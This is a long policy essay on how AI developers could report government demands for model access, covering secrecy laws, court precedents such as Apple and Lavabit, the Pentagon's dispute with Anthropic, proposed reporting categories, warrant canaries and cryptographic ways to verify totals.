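Companies must still obey existing Section 702 directives, even though the law lapsed in June. The surveillance court can hold a company in contempt for ignoring one, and companies that comply keep their protection from lawsuits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Once the court's current approval ends in March 2027, the government will generally need a separate order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

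One bill before Congress would renew Section 702 unchanged. Another would require a warrant for searches about Americans and narrow the definition of a provider. In mid-November negotiators had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The rules on reporting bands are in a different part of FISA, which did not lapse.

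Even if FISA covers AI developers, it lets the government conduct surveillance, not acquire products. A directive might require a developer to copy a foreign target's chats as they arrive, but it probably could not require the developer to supply a model for planning military operations. FISA's gag, which weakened surveillance reports the most, would therefore cover relatively few demands for model access.

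Some orders could fall into both categories. One might require an AI developer to make its model flag conversations about a certain subject, much as Yahoo had to scan its customers' email. Such an order would change how the model worked for every user but, like Yahoo's, would hardly show in the published figures.

### British notices

The secrecy rule for technical capability notices under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act is even stricter, and it also binds anyone who works for the company. The company can't publish even a count of the notices it has received without the home secretary's permission, because the count would reveal that a notice exists.

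These notices apply to telecommunications operators, which the Act defines broadly enough to include services that help people create, manage or store communications. That may well cover a chatbot with British users, though no public ruling has tested this. Like FISA directives, the notices are used for surveillance. The safety tests that Britain's AI Security Institute runs by agreement with developers aren't covered by this rule, so a company could report them unless the agreement forbids it. Classified work for the British government would fall under the Official Secrets Act, which also applies to contractors.

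### Apple's software and Lavabit's keys

In two American cases from the 2010s, a court ordered a company to give investigators technical help that went well beyond handing over a customer's file. These cases suggest what might happen if an AI developer were ordered to provide a custom model or model weights.

In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. The order required Apple to write software that would disable this feature, let the FBI enter guesses electronically and remove the delays between them. Apple could keep the software on its own premises and restrict it to that one phone. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions.

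Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, published an open letter refusing to comply with the order. Apple estimated the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It argued that the old law did not allow the order, and that forcing engineers to write code violated the First Amendment. In late March the FBI withdrew its request because an outside party had unlocked the phone, so no appeals court ruled on the arguments.

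The public could follow this dispute because the government chose not to keep it secret. *The New York Times* reported that Apple had asked the FBI to file its application under seal, but that the government filed it publicly.

In the summer of 2013 the FBI wanted data about one customer of Lavabit, an encrypted email service with about 400,000 users. The customer was later identified as Edward Snowden. A court ordered Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, to hand over the private encryption keys that protected all his customers' traffic. Levison offered to collect the one customer's data himself, but prosecutors refused. He first delivered the keys as an 11-page printout in tiny type, and the judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy.

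The court had sealed the case, so Levison could not tell his customers about it. On 8 August he closed the service and wrote that he was not allowed to explain why. A judge unsealed much of the record in October. The following year an appeals court upheld the contempt finding. It did not decide whether the government could demand the keys, because Levison had not properly raised his objections in the lower court.

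An order for a custom model would resemble Apple's case. The developer would have to build something new, many employees would probably know about it, and the company could object to the burden and to being forced to write code. An order for model weights would be more like the one for Lavabit's keys. The weights already exist, a few people can copy them, and users would notice nothing. An agency with the weights could also retrain the model without the developer's help, so the developer would have no later demands for new versions to report.

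The comparison has limits, because judges issued both orders to help investigators obtain evidence. An agency that wanted to use a model, rather than search it for evidence, would probably need a contract or another power such as the Defense Production Act. Also, Lavabit's customers learned that something was wrong only because Levison gave up his business, which a large developer is unlikely to do.

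### Is there a constitutional right to disclose?

A developer barred from mentioning a government demand could argue that the ban is a prior restraint, which forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, explain that courts presume classic prior restraints unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They apply this test to proposals for classifying AI research. They also think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights and that a licensing system for releases could survive in court. If they are right, a developer has a weaker constitutional claim to release a model than to tell the public that the government blocked the release.

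The argument should be strongest where no statute requires secrecy. To order Anthropic not to mention an "is informed" letter, officials would need both a legal basis and a justification under the First Amendment. They can't use threats instead. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private parties in order to punish or suppress someone else's speech, and Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic applied the related ban on retaliation.

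The surveillance cases, by contrast, show that courts may let the government restrict disclosure when it claims a danger to national security. Twitter lost its case even under strict scrutiny, and the judges treated its totals as information from a confidential government process. A developer could argue that its own refusal to build a model is not such information, but Twitter lost even though it had compiled its totals itself.

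Companies can also sign away much of their right to speak. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without the review that his employment agreement required. Although the government accepted, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained nothing classified, the Supreme Court enforced the agreement in 1980 and gave the government his profits. A court might be less strict with a company that had agreed to the Pentagon's disclosure clause than with an intelligence officer, but the company would struggle to argue that it had not been warned.

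### What a developer could publish today

A developer could now publish individual entries for informal requests, "is informed" letters and unsealed court orders without permission. The same goes for Defense Production Act orders on ordinary terms, and for contract demands received before it agreed to any restriction. It can report the number of FISA demands and national security letters only in bands. It can't mention a British notice, a sealed order or a secret programme unless a court or the government allows it.

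Nobody has shown that any of the dozen or so known demands came through FISA or a British notice, and companies have lawfully discussed several of them in public. These cases may make the law look more permissive than it is, because demands that companies must keep secret are the least likely to become known.

Defence contracts are the most important uncertain case, because agencies use them to ask for custom models and fewer safeguards. A developer can usually report that such a contract exists. But under the standard clause, it can't reveal what the agency asked for without approval from a contracting officer, who works for the department that made the request.

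## What a report on model access would have to count

A developer with permission to publish everything would still have to decide what to count. Companies find this hard with their existing reports, and Ross notes that it can be unclear what counts as a "government demand". But most user-data requests are easy to recognise. A subpoena, for example, is a document from outside the company that states its legal basis, and the company gains nothing from receiving it.

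A demand for model access may start as a sales meeting, a draft contract or a telephone call, and the developer may want the business. Vodafone's *Law Enforcement Disclosure report* (2014) states that the telephone company does not and cannot seek to profit from helping law enforcement. Anthropic, by contrast, risked losing a $200 million defence contract in its dispute with the Pentagon (Gioino, 2026, *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei’s principled stand*). In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused the Pentagon's terms but wrote that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to supply custom models to national security customers and strongly preferred to go on serving the department. Listing those custom models as government demands would wrongly make Anthropic look like a reluctant supplier, but if the company left them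 out, readers would miss some of the largest changes that any government has obtained.

It can also be hard to tell which side in a negotiation is making the demand. *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes Anthropic and the Pentagon as each insisting on its own terms.

Some demands begin without a document. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) trace the June export controls to a call between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and White House officials about an unrelated subject. Jassy mentioned that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The next day, the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw its models. The Commerce Department sent its letter after that.

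### GNI's five types of intervention

GNI's policy brief sorts what governments do about AI into five types:

- **Hard governance** means binding laws, regulations and court orders, including export controls.
- **Soft governance** means non-binding standards, guidelines and principles, such as Singapore's voluntary tools for testing AI systems.
- **Investment** means public money, or private money that a government encourages or coordinates, for research, computing power or particular companies.
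- **Procurement and usage** covers the conditions that governments set as customers. One example is a 2025 US order that limits federal contracts to AI systems free from "top-down ideological bias".
- **Informal influence** includes "jawboning", in which officials use threats or the prospect of losing benefits to change what a company does. In Missouri, for example, the attorney general threatened to investigate AI companies over alleged political bias.

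These types describe how a government acts, and it can pursue the same aim through several of them. GNI classes Britain's agreement to test models before launch as informal influence. The American arrangement for early access began with a voluntary executive order, which is closer to soft governance. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic started as procurement and became hard governance when the department designated the company a supply chain risk.

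A count by type would therefore show how much pressure was formal and how much informal, but not what officials wanted. It would also include a lot that has little to do with model access, such as subsidies for data centres. A report on model access would be more useful if it grouped demands by what the government asked for and noted the GNI type in each entry. Readers could then see, for example, whether most requests to delay a release came with a legal order.

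### Deciding what counts as one demand

GNI doesn't turn its classification into a reporting form, so any form has to start by defining a demand. A workable definition would cover any request from a government body for a developer to depart from what it offers ordinary commercial customers, or from its own plans for releasing a model. That would include the US health agency's request for Claude to refuse fewer of its prompts and the Pentagon's proposal for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", even though OpenAI says it turned the proposal down. It would exclude an agency's purchase of standard ChatGPT licences.

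The report would not count laws that apply to every company, because anyone can read them. GNI cites a Chinese rule that training data must reflect "core socialist values". A developer would leave out that rule but include an official's instruction to retrain a particular model to comply with it.

Under this definition, if a developer's sales staff offer an agency a model with weaker safeguards before anyone asks, the company could say that it received no demand. The report should therefore include departures that the developer proposed itself, and each entry should state who proposed the change.

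Spoken requests need a written record. GNI recommends that companies document government interventions and decide in advance what to do when a government gives no written directive. After a call, a developer could send the official a short summary of the request and ask for corrections. Even without a reply, the developer would have a dated note to count.

#### One request or twenty-four?

The size of a demand is harder to measure. Vodafone gives the example of one warrant that covers five people, each with eight communications services and several devices. Companies could record it as one warrant or as more than 100 instances of access. Vodafone chose to count warrants because each one formally records a decision by the state to intrude on someone's privacy.

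Demands for models often have no equivalent of a warrant. Suppose a defence ministry sends one email asking for three models on two networks, with four safeguards removed from each installation. The developer could report one request, six installations or 24 removed safeguards.

A developer could also count such requests differently depending on whether it accepted or refused them. If it accepted one and refused another, it would have refused half. But if it counted the accepted request once and split the refused one into 24, it could claim to have refused 24 out of 25, or 96%.

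Publishing the number of requests and a separate figure for their extent would prevent this. Each request would count once, whatever its size, and the company would calculate its refusal rate only from the number of requests. Redrafts of the same request would not count again, so the months of emails between Amodei and the Pentagon would count as one request. A contract revision that gave an agency something more would count as a new request.

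Counting some cases would still require judgment. Anthropic could reasonably report the events of 12 June as one demand that changed within hours, or as two demands, the first to fix or withdraw its models and the second to bar foreign nationals. A short description of these events would be more useful to readers than the count.

Adding up several developers' reports could also count the same government demand more than once. Vodafone warns that if an agency sends the same demand to five companies, their combined totals will suggest five demands. The Pentagon's policy on "any lawful use" reached several developers, and each would correctly report it. The total would show how many companies the policy affected, but not how many separate decisions the government made.

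### Seven categories and a line for anything else

The categories proposed below cover the kinds of demand that have become public since 2025, along with transfers of weights and changes to training. Every entry would also give the date, the type of agency, the legal basis, the form of the request, who proposed it, how the developer responded and whether the arrangement is still in force.

| Category | What it covers | Unit of extent | Further detail to record | How a company could game it |
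|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted use | Permission for a purpose that the usage policy forbids | Purposes | Old and new wording | Remove the ban from the public policy first |
| Removal of safeguards | Weaker filters, fewer refusals or less monitoring | Safeguards removed from each model | Purpose and duration | Call the change a routine setting |
| Custom model | A version trained or configured for a government customer | Versions delivered | Main differences from the commercial model | Describe a new model as an update |
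| Transfer of weights | A copy on a system that the developer does not control | Copies on separate networks | Who may copy, retrain or delete it | Deliver it to a contractor and leave out the agency |
| Access before release | Government use or testing before the public launch | Models | Number of days, and any changes officials asked for | Count a standing agreement once and omit the models |
| Limits on release | A delay, a withdrawal or a ban on certain users | Models affected | Who lost access, and for how long | Present the limit as the company's own decision |
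| Changes to training or outputs | Different data, instructions or answers for ordinary users | Changes | Subject and countries affected | Include the change in a general policy update |

The first category depends on the developer's own rules, which the developer can rewrite. Suppose a company's policy forbids military targeting and a defence ministry asks for an exception. If the company deletes the ban for everyone, the ministry no longer needs an exception and the report has nothing to list. To close this gap, the company would have to compare each request with the policy in force at the start of the reporting period and disclose any policy change that followed a government request.

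Contractors create a similar gap for custom models and weights. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, for instance, runs Claude inside software from the data company Palantir, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). A developer in that position might say it had supplied a company rather than the military. The report should count the final government user if the developer knows who that is.

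A demand to limit the release of an unannounced model is probably the easiest to hide. The developer would have to report it after launching or abandoning the model.

A report on government demands would miss changes a developer made to its model's outputs because it guessed what officials wanted. For example, a developer might adjust its model's political answers to qualify for federal contracts under the 2025 order, without any official asking it to. GNI notes that the order doesn't make clear how to define bias or show that a system has none, which gives a cautious company a reason to change more than it needs to. The change would count if an agency required it in a contract.

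Companies should report a zero for each category in which they received no requests. Ross explains that some telephone companies leave out a category because they refuse all requests of that kind and so have no data on them. A developer with a blanket policy against handing over weights might do the same, and readers would not know whether governments had asked. The entry should show how many requests the company refused, or explain why it didn't record them.

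An eighth line, for other demands, would cover unforeseen cases. On 27 February, Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation as a security risk and, in the same post, directed the company to continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes both the designation and the order. An order to keep supplying a model fits none of the other seven categories.

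### When the government no longer has to ask

A count of requests is useless when an agency has direct access. Vodafone was one of the first telephone companies to explain this publicly. Its 2014 report covered 29 countries and gave the number of demands in each, except where the law or the authorities prevented it or a public body already published the figures. In most countries, an agency had to send Vodafone a demand before it could listen to a customer's calls, and Vodafone controlled the equipment that carried out the demand.

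In a few countries, the law required a permanent link between the agency and Vodafone's network. The agency could use the link without telling Vodafone, so Vodafone received no demands for interception. A table of demands would show none for such a country, even though the state might be listening to more people there than anywhere else.

Vodafone did not name these countries, reportedly because it feared retaliation against its staff. *Vodafone's Transparency Report*, an analysis by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, cites the *Guardian*'s figure of "about six". Readers learned of the direct access only because the company explained it in words. The report also urged governments to change laws that let agencies into a network without the operator's knowledge and control.

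#### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

Something similar can happen when a developer puts model weights on a closed government network. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative with an armed escort brought the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which helps maintain the US nuclear arsenal. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes a Vox article describing the delivery.

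Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, which was by then on a classified network. Researchers at two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine. The planned work included studying how plutonium ages. Staff adopted the model quickly, and one of them told Vox he was surprised by how dependent people had become on it.

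A report on model access would list OpenAI's transfer of o3 as one entry. Scientists at three laboratories could then use the model every day for years without adding another. If OpenAI published only new requests, its next report would show no transfers, and a reader might assume the arrangement had ended.

The report should list every arrangement still in force at the end of the reporting period, as well as new requests. If an agency has a copy of a model's weights, the report should also state whether the agency may retrain the model or move it to another network, and when it must delete its copy. Companies might be more likely to negotiate an end date if they had to publish it.

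The comparison with Vodafone has limits. National laws required Vodafone to allow direct access, whereas OpenAI entered a partnership and promoted it. OpenAI also kept some involvement. Its *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* promises "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, along with safety advice from OpenAI researchers with clearances. Those researchers might learn a lot about how the laboratories use o3, though secrecy rules would limit what they could tell the rest of the company. And because a copy of o3 doesn't include OpenAI's later models, the laboratories would have to return to OpenAI for each new one, whereas Vodafone's permanent links carried whatever passed through the network.

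### What developers can see of military use

A developer can report what it supplied more easily than what a government did with it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of US operations against Iran, a missile strike killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, in which Claude and other AI tools help find and rank targets and match them with weapons.

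In a June interview reported in *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026), Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike: "We don't know exactly how these models were used." He also said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. The Next Web found these statements hard to reconcile, since someone who doesn't know how a model was used can't know whether a person made the decision. Amodei said only that he *thought* the principle had been followed. But if Anthropic had written "no known violations" in a transparency report, readers could easily have assumed it had investigated.

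In April the company also told the appeals court that it had no visibility into its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic had a strong interest in saying this, because the government had defended the designation by warning that the company could tamper with Claude. But Amodei's answer about Minab fits the court filing, and it was embarrassing for a chief executive to admit in an interview.

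Telephone companies have a milder version of this problem. Vodafone says its staff process demands "blind", without knowing the purpose of an investigation or whether the agency will use the information lawfully. But they know which customer's data they are handing over. A developer whose model runs on a classified network may not know when someone uses it.

For this reason, the report should state whether the developer can see individual uses, overall statistics or nothing under each arrangement in force. What the developer can see depends partly on what it negotiates, as the role of OpenAI's cleared researchers suggests. Readers could then tell whether a company had looked for misuse and found none, or had no means of looking.

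### A trial form for Anthropic, January to August 2026

Anthropic is the easiest developer to test these categories on, because its disputes with the government made so much information public. The table below uses only public facts, so it may omit demands that Anthropic received but that never became public. It includes demands that began before January if they were still open. A question mark marks an uncertain cell.

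| Category | Demand | Agency | Legal basis | Response | In force on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted use | Claude for "all lawful uses", from autumn 2025 | Pentagon | Contract talks, with threats to use two laws | Refused two uses | No agreement known ? |
| Removal of safeguards | Tests of Mythos 5 with key filters off, July ? | UK AI Security Institute | None known ? | Allowed it ? | Unclear ? |
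| Custom model | No new request known ? | – | – | – | Claude Gov ? |
| Transfer of weights | No request known ? | – | – | – | Claude on classified networks; control of weights unclear ? |
| Access before release | Preview of Mythos, by April ? | Several agencies | None known ? | Gave briefings, then access | Unclear ? |
| Access before release | Review framework, 4 August | White House | Voluntary, under the June order | Agreed | Yes, but models submitted unknown ? |
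| Limits on release | Supply chain designations, March | Pentagon | Two supply chain laws | Sued | One of the two |
| Limits on release | End a telecoms company's access to Mythos, spring | Not named ? | None known ? | Complied | Unclear ? |
| Limits on release | No foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Commerce Department | "Is informed" letter | Complied and objected | No |
| Changes to training or outputs | Safeguards for Fable 5 that nobody can bypass, June ? | Not named ? | None known ? | Unclear ? | Unclear ? |
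| Other | Continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months, 27 February | Pentagon | None known ? | Had already offered to | Unclear ? |

Several cells are judgment calls. The designations are listed as limits on release because they restricted military contractors as well as the Pentagon. President Trump's order that federal agencies stop using Claude is not listed, because a customer that stops buying a product isn't asking the developer to change it. The complaint names five agencies that acted on the order or reportedly did so. But the order was also part of the pressure on Anthropic over the "all lawful uses" demand, so the company would need to mention it in the entry for that demand.

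The entry on the telecoms company comes from Herrera and Nolan, whose source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic cut off access soon after the government asked. They also report that Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos, and that the administration approved it. The table leaves this out because it is unclear whether the government had asked for the list. Anthropic later added about 50 organisations, which reportedly damaged officials' trust in the company. This suggests that officials thought they had some say over who was on the list. Only Anthropic or the government could confirm whether Anthropic needed officials' approval or shared the list as a courtesy.

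#### What the form would add to the news

Of the 49 cells with an entry, 23 are uncertain. The only complete rows are for the supply chain designations and the export-control letter, which were formal orders that Anthropic publicly opposed. Five of the nine demands have no known legal basis. A close reader of the news could have collected all these facts but might not have noticed how little outsiders know about the informal requests.

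Anthropic could fill in many of the question marks. It presumably knows whether the British institute asked for the filters to be off or Anthropic offered, and which agency wanted the telecoms company removed. It also knows whether any government holds a copy of Claude's weights. The two rows with no known request might be the most informative, because Anthropic could either confirm that there were none or reveal one that wasn't publicly known. Anthropic might need a contracting officer's approval to publish some details of the Pentagon entries, and no entry could show what the military had done with Claude.

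The same table for Google or xAI would be much emptier, because so little is public about their agreements with the Pentagon. Readers would therefore probably learn more from a form completed by either company than from one completed by Anthropic.

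## Could outsiders check what a developer reports?

If Anthropic wrote "none" beside transfers of weights on the trial form, outsiders could doubt the answer for two reasons. The company might have a record of a transfer and publish a false figure anyway. Or someone might have agreed to a request for weights without entering it in the records the company uses to compile its report. Auditors could catch the false figure by checking those records, but they would have to look elsewhere to find the unrecorded request. Unrecorded requests are the harder problem for model access, because officials can make a request by telephone and may want to keep it secret as much as the developer does.

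### Warrant canaries

A warrant canary is a regular statement that a company has not received a secret demand. The reporting bands apply only to companies under a gag order, so a company that has never received such a demand is free to say so. If one arrives, the company leaves the statement out of its next report, and readers can infer that it may have received one. Gerwitz (2016), in *Reddit suspected to have been served with an NSL*, explains the legal theory that courts can order people to keep silent but can't compel them to lie.

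The best-known case is the discussion site Reddit. In early 2015 it stated that it had never received a national security letter, a FISA order or any other classified request for user information. Its next annual report, published on 31 March 2016, omitted the statement, as Fortune (2016) reported the following day. When users asked about it, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said he had been advised not to say anything. Just Security called such statements "legally experimental". The Daily Dot noted that one website listed more than 60 technology companies with canaries of some kind, and that Australia prohibits them.

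No American court is publicly known to have decided whether canaries are lawful. A judge could treat removing the statement as a disclosure that the gag order forbids, and punish the company. In *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died* (2016), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that he had long doubted this "high-school trick" would fool judges, though he conceded that canaries seemed to be working so far. He added that a national security letter can affect one user or millions, and that nobody outside Reddit could tell which kind it had received or whether it was fighting the demand.

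A warrant canary contains no figures, so it can't help anyone check the ones a company reports. Removing it can reveal a demand that would otherwise be missing from a report, but only the first one, because a company can't remove the same statement twice. A dishonest company could also leave the statement in place after receiving a demand, and a company that removed it might only have redesigned its report.

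Canaries suit AI developers with defence contracts even less well. A company that supplies models for classified networks has probably already received classified requests about them, so it could not truthfully publish a general denial. It could publish a narrower statement, for example that no government holds a copy of its weights. But removing that statement later would reveal something about a particular contract, and the Pentagon could treat the removal as a breach of its disclosure clause. The argument about compelled lies would then be weaker, because the company would have accepted the restriction when it signed the contract.

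#### Coded payments to Israel

Israel's government reportedly negotiated a private warning system. In October 2025, the *Guardian*, working with two Israeli news outlets, reported on leaked finance ministry documents about Israel's Project Nimbus cloud contract with Google and Amazon. The ministry feared that a foreign court might order one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and forbid it to tell Israel. According to The Wire, the contract therefore required the companies to send Israel a payment, called "special compensation", based on the dialling code of the country that had obtained the data. For example, according to Android Authority, 1,000 shekels would mean the United States (+1) and 4,500 shekels would mean Denmark (+45).

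A coded payment is harder to defend in court than a canary, which depends on silence, because the payment is a deliberate message. Legal experts said the messages could break American rules that require a company to keep a subpoena secret, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Israeli officials had also noted that the companies might have to violate either the contract or their legal obligations. Neither company answered the newspaper's questions about whether it had used the code. Amazon said it had no processes for getting around its confidentiality obligations. Google denied being involved in anything illegal.

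The reported clause would inform only one customer. Google's public figures on data requests would look the same whether or not it had made such a payment. However, an auditor who had access to the company's accounts and knew the code might notice an unusual transfer, such as one of 4,500 shekels.

### Reviewers with access to the records

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) already arranges confidential reviews of how its member companies handle government demands. According to its *Assessment FAQ*, an independent assessor examines each company every two to three years, reviewing its procedures and a set of cases that show how they worked in practice. GNI's board, drawn from all its member groups, then decides whether the company is making "good-faith efforts" to follow GNI's principles and is improving over time. If it isn't, the board can ask for corrections, place the company under special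 review or end its membership.

Companies have considerable influence over these reviews. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) lets a company choose its assessor from an accredited pool and add its own confidentiality terms to their agreement. The company may also draft most of the answers, which the assessor then verifies. A typical assessment includes eight cases, and the company identifies those about government demands with help from a GNI committee. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo withheld some information as confidential legal advice in the first assessments that included such cases, according to GNI's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014).

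The public learns little from the results. GNI combines the cases in its public reports and removes most identifying details so that companies will discuss sensitive demands openly with the board. In the 2021/2022 round, the board used largely confidential information to find that the companies assessed were making good-faith efforts, according to GNI's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments*. The next round covers 15 companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. GNI recommends in its policy brief on AI that these assessments include AI services where relevant.

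The Global Network Initiative (GNI) acknowledges that it can't check how a company handled each of thousands of requests. If an assessor picked eight cases at random from the 794 requests OpenAI received in the first half of 2026, each request would have about a 1% chance of being picked. Demands for model access are much rarer, so an assessor could probably read the file on every one and recalculate the totals, which would catch most false figures.

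To find missing demands, the assessor would have to start from evidence outside the report. Financial auditors do this when they pick a delivery note and check that the sale appears in the accounts. For an AI developer, this evidence would include lists of deployed models, contract revisions, release schedules and executives' calendars. If a launch was delayed by three weeks just after a call from the White House, the assessor could ask why the report had no entry for the call.

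#### What an auditor with a clearance could say

Some of this evidence would be classified, so the auditor would need a security clearance. Even then, an agency that had asked for a custom model could decide that the auditor had no "need to know" about it, as the FBI did with Twitter's lawyer.

If the agency did grant access, the auditor could check the classified entries and point out an omission to the developer's cleared staff. The auditor might also get permission to publish a sentence confirming that the totals matched the records, but could not reveal that the report had left out a classified transfer of weights, or name the agency involved. Outsiders might see, at most, that the auditor had declined to sign the usual sentence, and they would have to guess why, as Reddit's users did.

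Official reviewers have stronger rights of access, and some publish serious criticism. Canada's intelligence review agency, NSIRA, found that a military counter-intelligence unit's searches of computer systems had insufficient legal oversight. It recommended suspending the searches and published its findings with some passages removed. But a government can delay an entire report. According to the ACLU, the first Trump administration initially refused to release any part of a report on privacy safeguards for NSA surveillance, even with redactions. A private auditor working for a developer would have less power than these official reviewers to insist on publication.

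### Sealed entries and provable totals

Cryptography can let outsiders check a total without seeing the figures behind it. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system for secret court orders that make technology companies hand over user data in criminal cases. Judges often seal these orders for a limited time and then forget to unseal them, and nobody has complete national figures.

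Under the proposal, a judge who issues an order posts a cryptographic commitment to a public ledger that nobody can edit. The commitment is a number calculated from the order. Nobody can learn the order's contents from it, but the judge can't change the order afterwards without being caught. When the seal expires, the judge publishes the order, and anyone can confirm that it matches the commitment. The agency and the company also post commitments, along with zero-knowledge arguments, which prove a fact about hidden information without revealing that information. For example, an agency could prove that its request to a company matched a judge's order.

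The courts also produce statistics without showing each other their figures. Each court splits its count into random parts and sends them to different servers. No server can work out a court's count from the part it receives, but together the servers can calculate the total for all the courts.

In the table's small example, three courts have issued 2, 0 and 5 secret orders. Each court picks a secret random number. To make its commitment, it raises 2 to the number of orders, multiplies that by 3 raised to its secret number, and publishes the remainder after dividing by 23.

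| Court | Orders | Parts sent to three servers | Secret number | Calculation | Published commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4, 1, −3 | 3 | 2² × 3³ = 108 | 16 |
| B | 0 | −2, 5, −3 | 4 | 2⁰ × 3⁴ = 81 | 12 |
| C | 5 | 9, −6, 2 | 1 | 2⁵ × 3¹ = 96 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 11, 0, −4 | 8 | | |

The servers publish their subtotals of 11, 0 and −4, which add up to 7 orders. They add up the secret numbers in the same way and publish the result, 8. Anyone can then check these totals against the commitments:

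- The three commitments multiplied together give 16 × 12 × 4 = 768, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23.
- The published totals give 2⁷ × 3⁸ = 839,808, which also leaves a remainder of 9.

The remainders match because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. If the servers had reported 6 orders, the second remainder would have been 16 and the check would have failed.

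The commitments still hide the individual counts. Court B's 12 could also have come from 2 orders and a secret number of 1, because 2² × 3¹ = 12. With numbers this small, someone could cheat by finding a different secret total that makes 6 orders pass the check. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes such a total practically impossible to find.

The example uses a Pedersen commitment, which Frankle and colleagues mention because it hides its contents even from someone with unlimited computing power. Their design relies on the courts to supply honest figures for the statistics, whereas the example also checks the total against the commitments.

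But if Court B had issued one order and never entered it, the true total would be 8. Court B's commitment would still be 12, and the proof that the entries sum to 7 would still work. The proof shows that the entries were added correctly, but it doesn't show whether any are missing.

Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't ensure that a log matches real events. Their system gives agencies and companies a reason to log honestly, because each can see what the other did and report it to the judge. If the two collude, they can both leave the log blank. The remaining safeguard is a judge, who may ask for the missing records when prosecutors use the data as evidence.

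Most demands for model access would have neither safeguard. An official can ask for a model with fewer refusals without a judge's order, and the request is unlikely to lead to a trial. A ledger would stop a developer from changing an entry or removing its old reports, as X did, but it would do little to reveal a telephone call that neither side had recorded.

But the method could answer part of the security objection to publishing. Five developers could, for example, prove that together they had received seven requests for custom models, without revealing which of them had received any. This would make it harder for an adversary to work out which supplier an agency had chosen, though readers could no longer compare the companies. Computing power would not be an obstacle, since the servers in the 2018 tests took less than 20 seconds to add up simulated figures from 1,000 judges. Those tests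 used a prototype, which Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge whose ideas inspired the project, called a "proof of concept" (MIT CSAIL, 2018).

### What companies must tell investors

Companies that sell shares to the public have a stronger reason to be accurate, because investors can sue them over false statements. Their filings can also reveal details of government demands. In August 2022, Nvidia disclosed in a filing that the government required export licences for two of its AI chips and that about $400 million in sales to China was at risk. In April 2025, it disclosed a similar requirement for another chip within a week of learning of it, and said it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion.

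Anthropic now has similar duties. Before its first public share sale in November 2026, it filed an S-1, the registration statement that US law requires. The form must describe the company's main risks and any important legal proceedings, which would cover a dispute like the one with the Pentagon. People who bought the shares can sue if the statement contains an important falsehood or omits an important fact that the rules require.

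Securities rules cover only facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. A ban on foreign users of a leading model would probably qualify. The US health agency's request for fewer refusals almost certainly would not, and a transfer of weights to a single laboratory might not either. Citizens may care a great deal about a demand that has no noticeable effect on revenue. The rules also keep classified information out of filings, so investors would not learn the details of secret defence work.

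In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over an omission under the main US securities rule against misleading statements unless it makes something the company did say misleading. A developer that says nothing about model access may therefore face less legal risk than one that publishes an incomplete list, and its lawyers might advise against publishing for this reason. But if the developer publishes a list and calls it complete, investors can challenge it for leaving out a request that matters to the share price.

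### Comparing lists and protecting insiders

Congress could require agencies to tell its committees about their demands for model access, in classified form where necessary. Committee staff could then compare the agencies' lists with the developers'. If the developers listed 12 demands, the agencies listed 10 and 8 appeared on both lists, the staff would know of 14 demands, including 2 that the developers had left out and 4 that the agencies had.

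Outsiders could also estimate how many demands were missing from both lists, using a method biologists use to count wild animals. The agencies listed 8 of the developers' 12 demands, or two-thirds. If the agencies' 10 demands were also two-thirds of all demands, the total would be 15, one more than the 14 on the two lists combined. The real number of missing demands would probably be higher, because the method assumes that each side leaves out demands independently, and an agency and a developer are likely to leave out the same embarrassing ones.

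The lists would also need a common definition of a demand. Otherwise the Pentagon might count one contract revision where a developer counted three custom models, and staff would waste time on differences that came only from how each side counted. Bellon and colleagues found that even two official totals for national security letters did not match.

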